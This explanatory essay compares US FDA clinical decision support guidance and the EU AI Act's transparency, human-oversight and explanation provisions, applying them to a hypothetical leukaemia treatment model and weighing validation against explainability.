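In the United States, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, it lets them review the reasons for its advice. In the European Union, most such software is regulated as a medical device whether or not it explains its advice, and the AI Act will add duties on transparency and human oversight. Both sets of rules rely partly on doctors to catch bad advice, but the experiments with antidepressants, chest X-rays and sepsis did not clearly show that explanations help doctors catch it.

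### The American test

Congress wrote the test into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
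3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

If a product meets all four conditions, its developer does not have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product's advice is accurate or helps patients. The conditions concern what the developer intends, so the law does not require proof that doctors review anything. The government can still bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

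The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the statutory conditions. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding conditions that were not in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA still listed the January guidance as final in September 2026.

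### Risk scores, single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA distinguishes recommendations from directives. A list of treatment options counts as a recommendation, even if the software ranks them, but a single specific output normally does not. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without a new law.

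The examples of this exception include risk scores. For each, the FDA also describes a change that would bring the software back under its oversight:

| Software the FDA would leave alone | Change that would bring it under oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or adds gene variants without established relevance |
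| Estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Adds medical images, or genomic data not accepted for this use |
| Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms and treatment history | Analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one type of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

The lung transplant score is supposed to help doctors and patients plan before the operation. Neither it nor the Riyadh model for the day of a child's transplant can show whether the patient would live longer without a transplant. The FDA's example does not require that comparison.

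The FDA's view is that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. It also says that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. It therefore treats a sepsis alarm as a device, and would almost certainly do the same with the AI Clinician, which recommends vasopressor doses in intensive care. But software that suggests several intravenous fluids from a patient's daily blood tests can be exempt.

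For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who should use the software, what data it needs, how it works, which patients' data it was trained on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag the patient's missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other methods, as long as a doctor can review the basis of the software's advice.

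### Applying the test to a leukaemia model

Suppose an American company wants to sell the Brazilian group's leukaemia model, with a list of feature attributions beside each recommendation.

The company first has to look at the model's inputs. The FDA counts genetic sequences and files of gene variants as patterns, and its examples of devices include software that reads such a file and recommends approved treatments. The model would therefore be a device if it read mutations from a sequencing file. It might not be a device if doctors typed in the mutations from a test report, because the FDA exempts software that lets doctors enter results from an authorised test for a lung cancer mutation and then lists matching drugs. The guidance does not mention gene expression, but 22 expression values from a sequencing machine would probably count as a pattern.

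Accepted medical sources must also support the relevance of each input. Age and white blood cell count easily meet this requirement, but expression of KIAA0141, a gene that Almeida and colleagues describe as new to research on this leukaemia, probably does not.

The clinical version of the model has a better chance of exemption because it uses ordinary patient data and the ELN risk group. The FDA might therefore never examine it, even though it was much less accurate than the expression version, which the FDA would probably oversee.

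The model also outputs a single treatment. Many patients with acute myeloid leukaemia have more than one reasonable option, so the exception for single recommendations would often not apply. The company could solve this by replacing the directive with a list of all four treatments in order of predicted survival, but the order would still be biased towards aggressive treatment.

Time is less of an obstacle. Doctors can usually wait a few days for test results before starting treatment, although the company might have to exclude patients with extremely high white blood cell counts, who sometimes need treatment within hours.

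The feature attributions help with the review condition. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because doctors can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". It also fails the condition because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or describe the training and validation data. The leukaemia company could fix the first problem with attributions. It could fix the others by listing the ten inputs and stating that the model was trained on about 217 patients and that the final test included 28.

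With these changes, the clinical version could plausibly reach doctors without FDA review. A doctor could then see that low-intensity therapy lowered predicted survival, read how the researchers built the model, and still not learn that the therapy looks harmful because doctors often give it to dying patients.

The FDA could object that the model lacks important data on patients' fitness, since it says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". However, developers usually judge for themselves whether their software is exempt, so the FDA might object only after a problem had come to light.

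### Transparency and oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that an independent body must assess, or a safety component of such a product. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including decision-support software. The leukaemia model would almost certainly be high-risk in the EU, and adding explanations could not exempt it.

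Its developer would have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. Device law already requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, though not necessarily from a randomised trial.

Two articles of the AI Act deal with how people understand and supervise a high-risk system. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, developers must make the system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

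Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Doctors who know about automation bias can still rely too much on the system, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often they catch wrong advice.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires feature attributions. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help people understand the output. Developers may still use attributions to show compliance, and an engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet Article 13.

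A warning in the instructions could be more useful for treatment choice. Article 13 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the developer of a survival model can foresee that doctors will change the treatment input from A to B and compare the two curves. The instructions should therefore state whether the difference between the curves is a credible estimate of the treatment effect. A hospital could reasonably argue that it can't use the output appropriately without this information.

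### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital could explain that its tumour board considered a model's prediction but rejected a transplant because of the patient's heart disease, and it would not have to show her Shapley values.

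Many patients would not have this right, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but not a leukaemia model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

EU data protection law gives people a similar right, mainly for fully automated decisions. It often doesn't apply when a doctor considers a prediction and then makes the decision. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have little practical effect because its scope is narrow and the data protection right already exists.

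### The postponed dates

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

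If a developer lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, a further exemption lets it keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. A leukaemia model launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without complying with Articles 13 and 14.

The delay does not cover Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right has formally applied since then. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the right before that.

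The duties for medical devices may also shrink before they take effect. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that AI Act duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, can be limited. MedTech Europe, an industry association, says in its *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that it has always wanted device law to contain the AI requirements, to avoid overlapping obligations. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move toward this, and Taylor Wessing expects that the AI Act would then apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

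### Validation or explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) argue against requiring clinical models to be explainable in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heatmap may show that a model relied on part of a lung, but not what it detected there. Doctors have to guess, and tend to assume it detected what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers tested models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals. Medicine has long accepted treatments on similar grounds, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

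The comparison with drugs is a good one, but most validation studies of prediction models don't meet the standard it sets. Drug trials compare patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. Validation of a survival model usually makes no such comparison, which is why the leukaemia models could score well and still lead to bad treatment decisions. Validation can replace explanation only if it tests those decisions.

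American policy has not moved clearly in that direction. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued its revised guidance on decision support. The decision-support guidance still refers developers to the version of the withdrawn document that an international forum of regulators published.

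Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, objects to explaining an opaque model after it is built. Such an explanation can't match the model everywhere, or it would be the same model. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor can't tell which patients those are. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

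The pneumonia study supports Rudin, because its readable models lost no accuracy and let experts correct the asthma term. But a readable model's estimate of a treatment's effect can still reflect the reasons doctors chose that treatment, as in the 2023 leukaemia model. Rudin's rule would make this mistake easier for an expert to find, but it would not stop a company from selling the model.

Other defenders of explanations are more concerned with individual rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reasons for it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses available on the Austrian social ministry's website, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

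Validation can't replace explanations for finding errors in a patient's record. Suppose a clerk wrongly records heart failure for one patient in 500. The errors would hardly affect the model's measured accuracy, but one of these patients could miss out on intensive chemotherapy. If her explanation lists heart failure, she or her doctor can correct the record. A plain list of the inputs would expose the same error, but if there are 200 of them, an attribution could help by putting the most influential first.

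People who want to challenge a rule rather than a data error may need to see how the result changes for other patients, as Sarah Meredith did with the web calculator for the liver score.

To give informed consent, a patient choosing between two treatments mainly needs to know the likely benefits and harms of each, and how certain they are. An attribution for a single survival prediction contains none of this. Some still defend explanations as necessary for consent, since a patient can hardly agree to a plan if nobody can tell her the reasons for it. But her doctor could explain the plan honestly without attributions, for instance by telling her that a model predicts longer survival with a transplant but that nobody has tested in a trial whether acting on its predictions helps patients.

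The FDA could require this kind of disclosure without a new law. One of its examples of exempt software ranks chemotherapy drugs using published clinical studies, and the developer gives doctors a summary of each study's strength, including whether it was randomised. The FDA could recommend the same for software that ranks treatments using patient records. The leukaemia company would then have to tell doctors that its ranking was based on 272 patients whose treatments were not randomly assigned.
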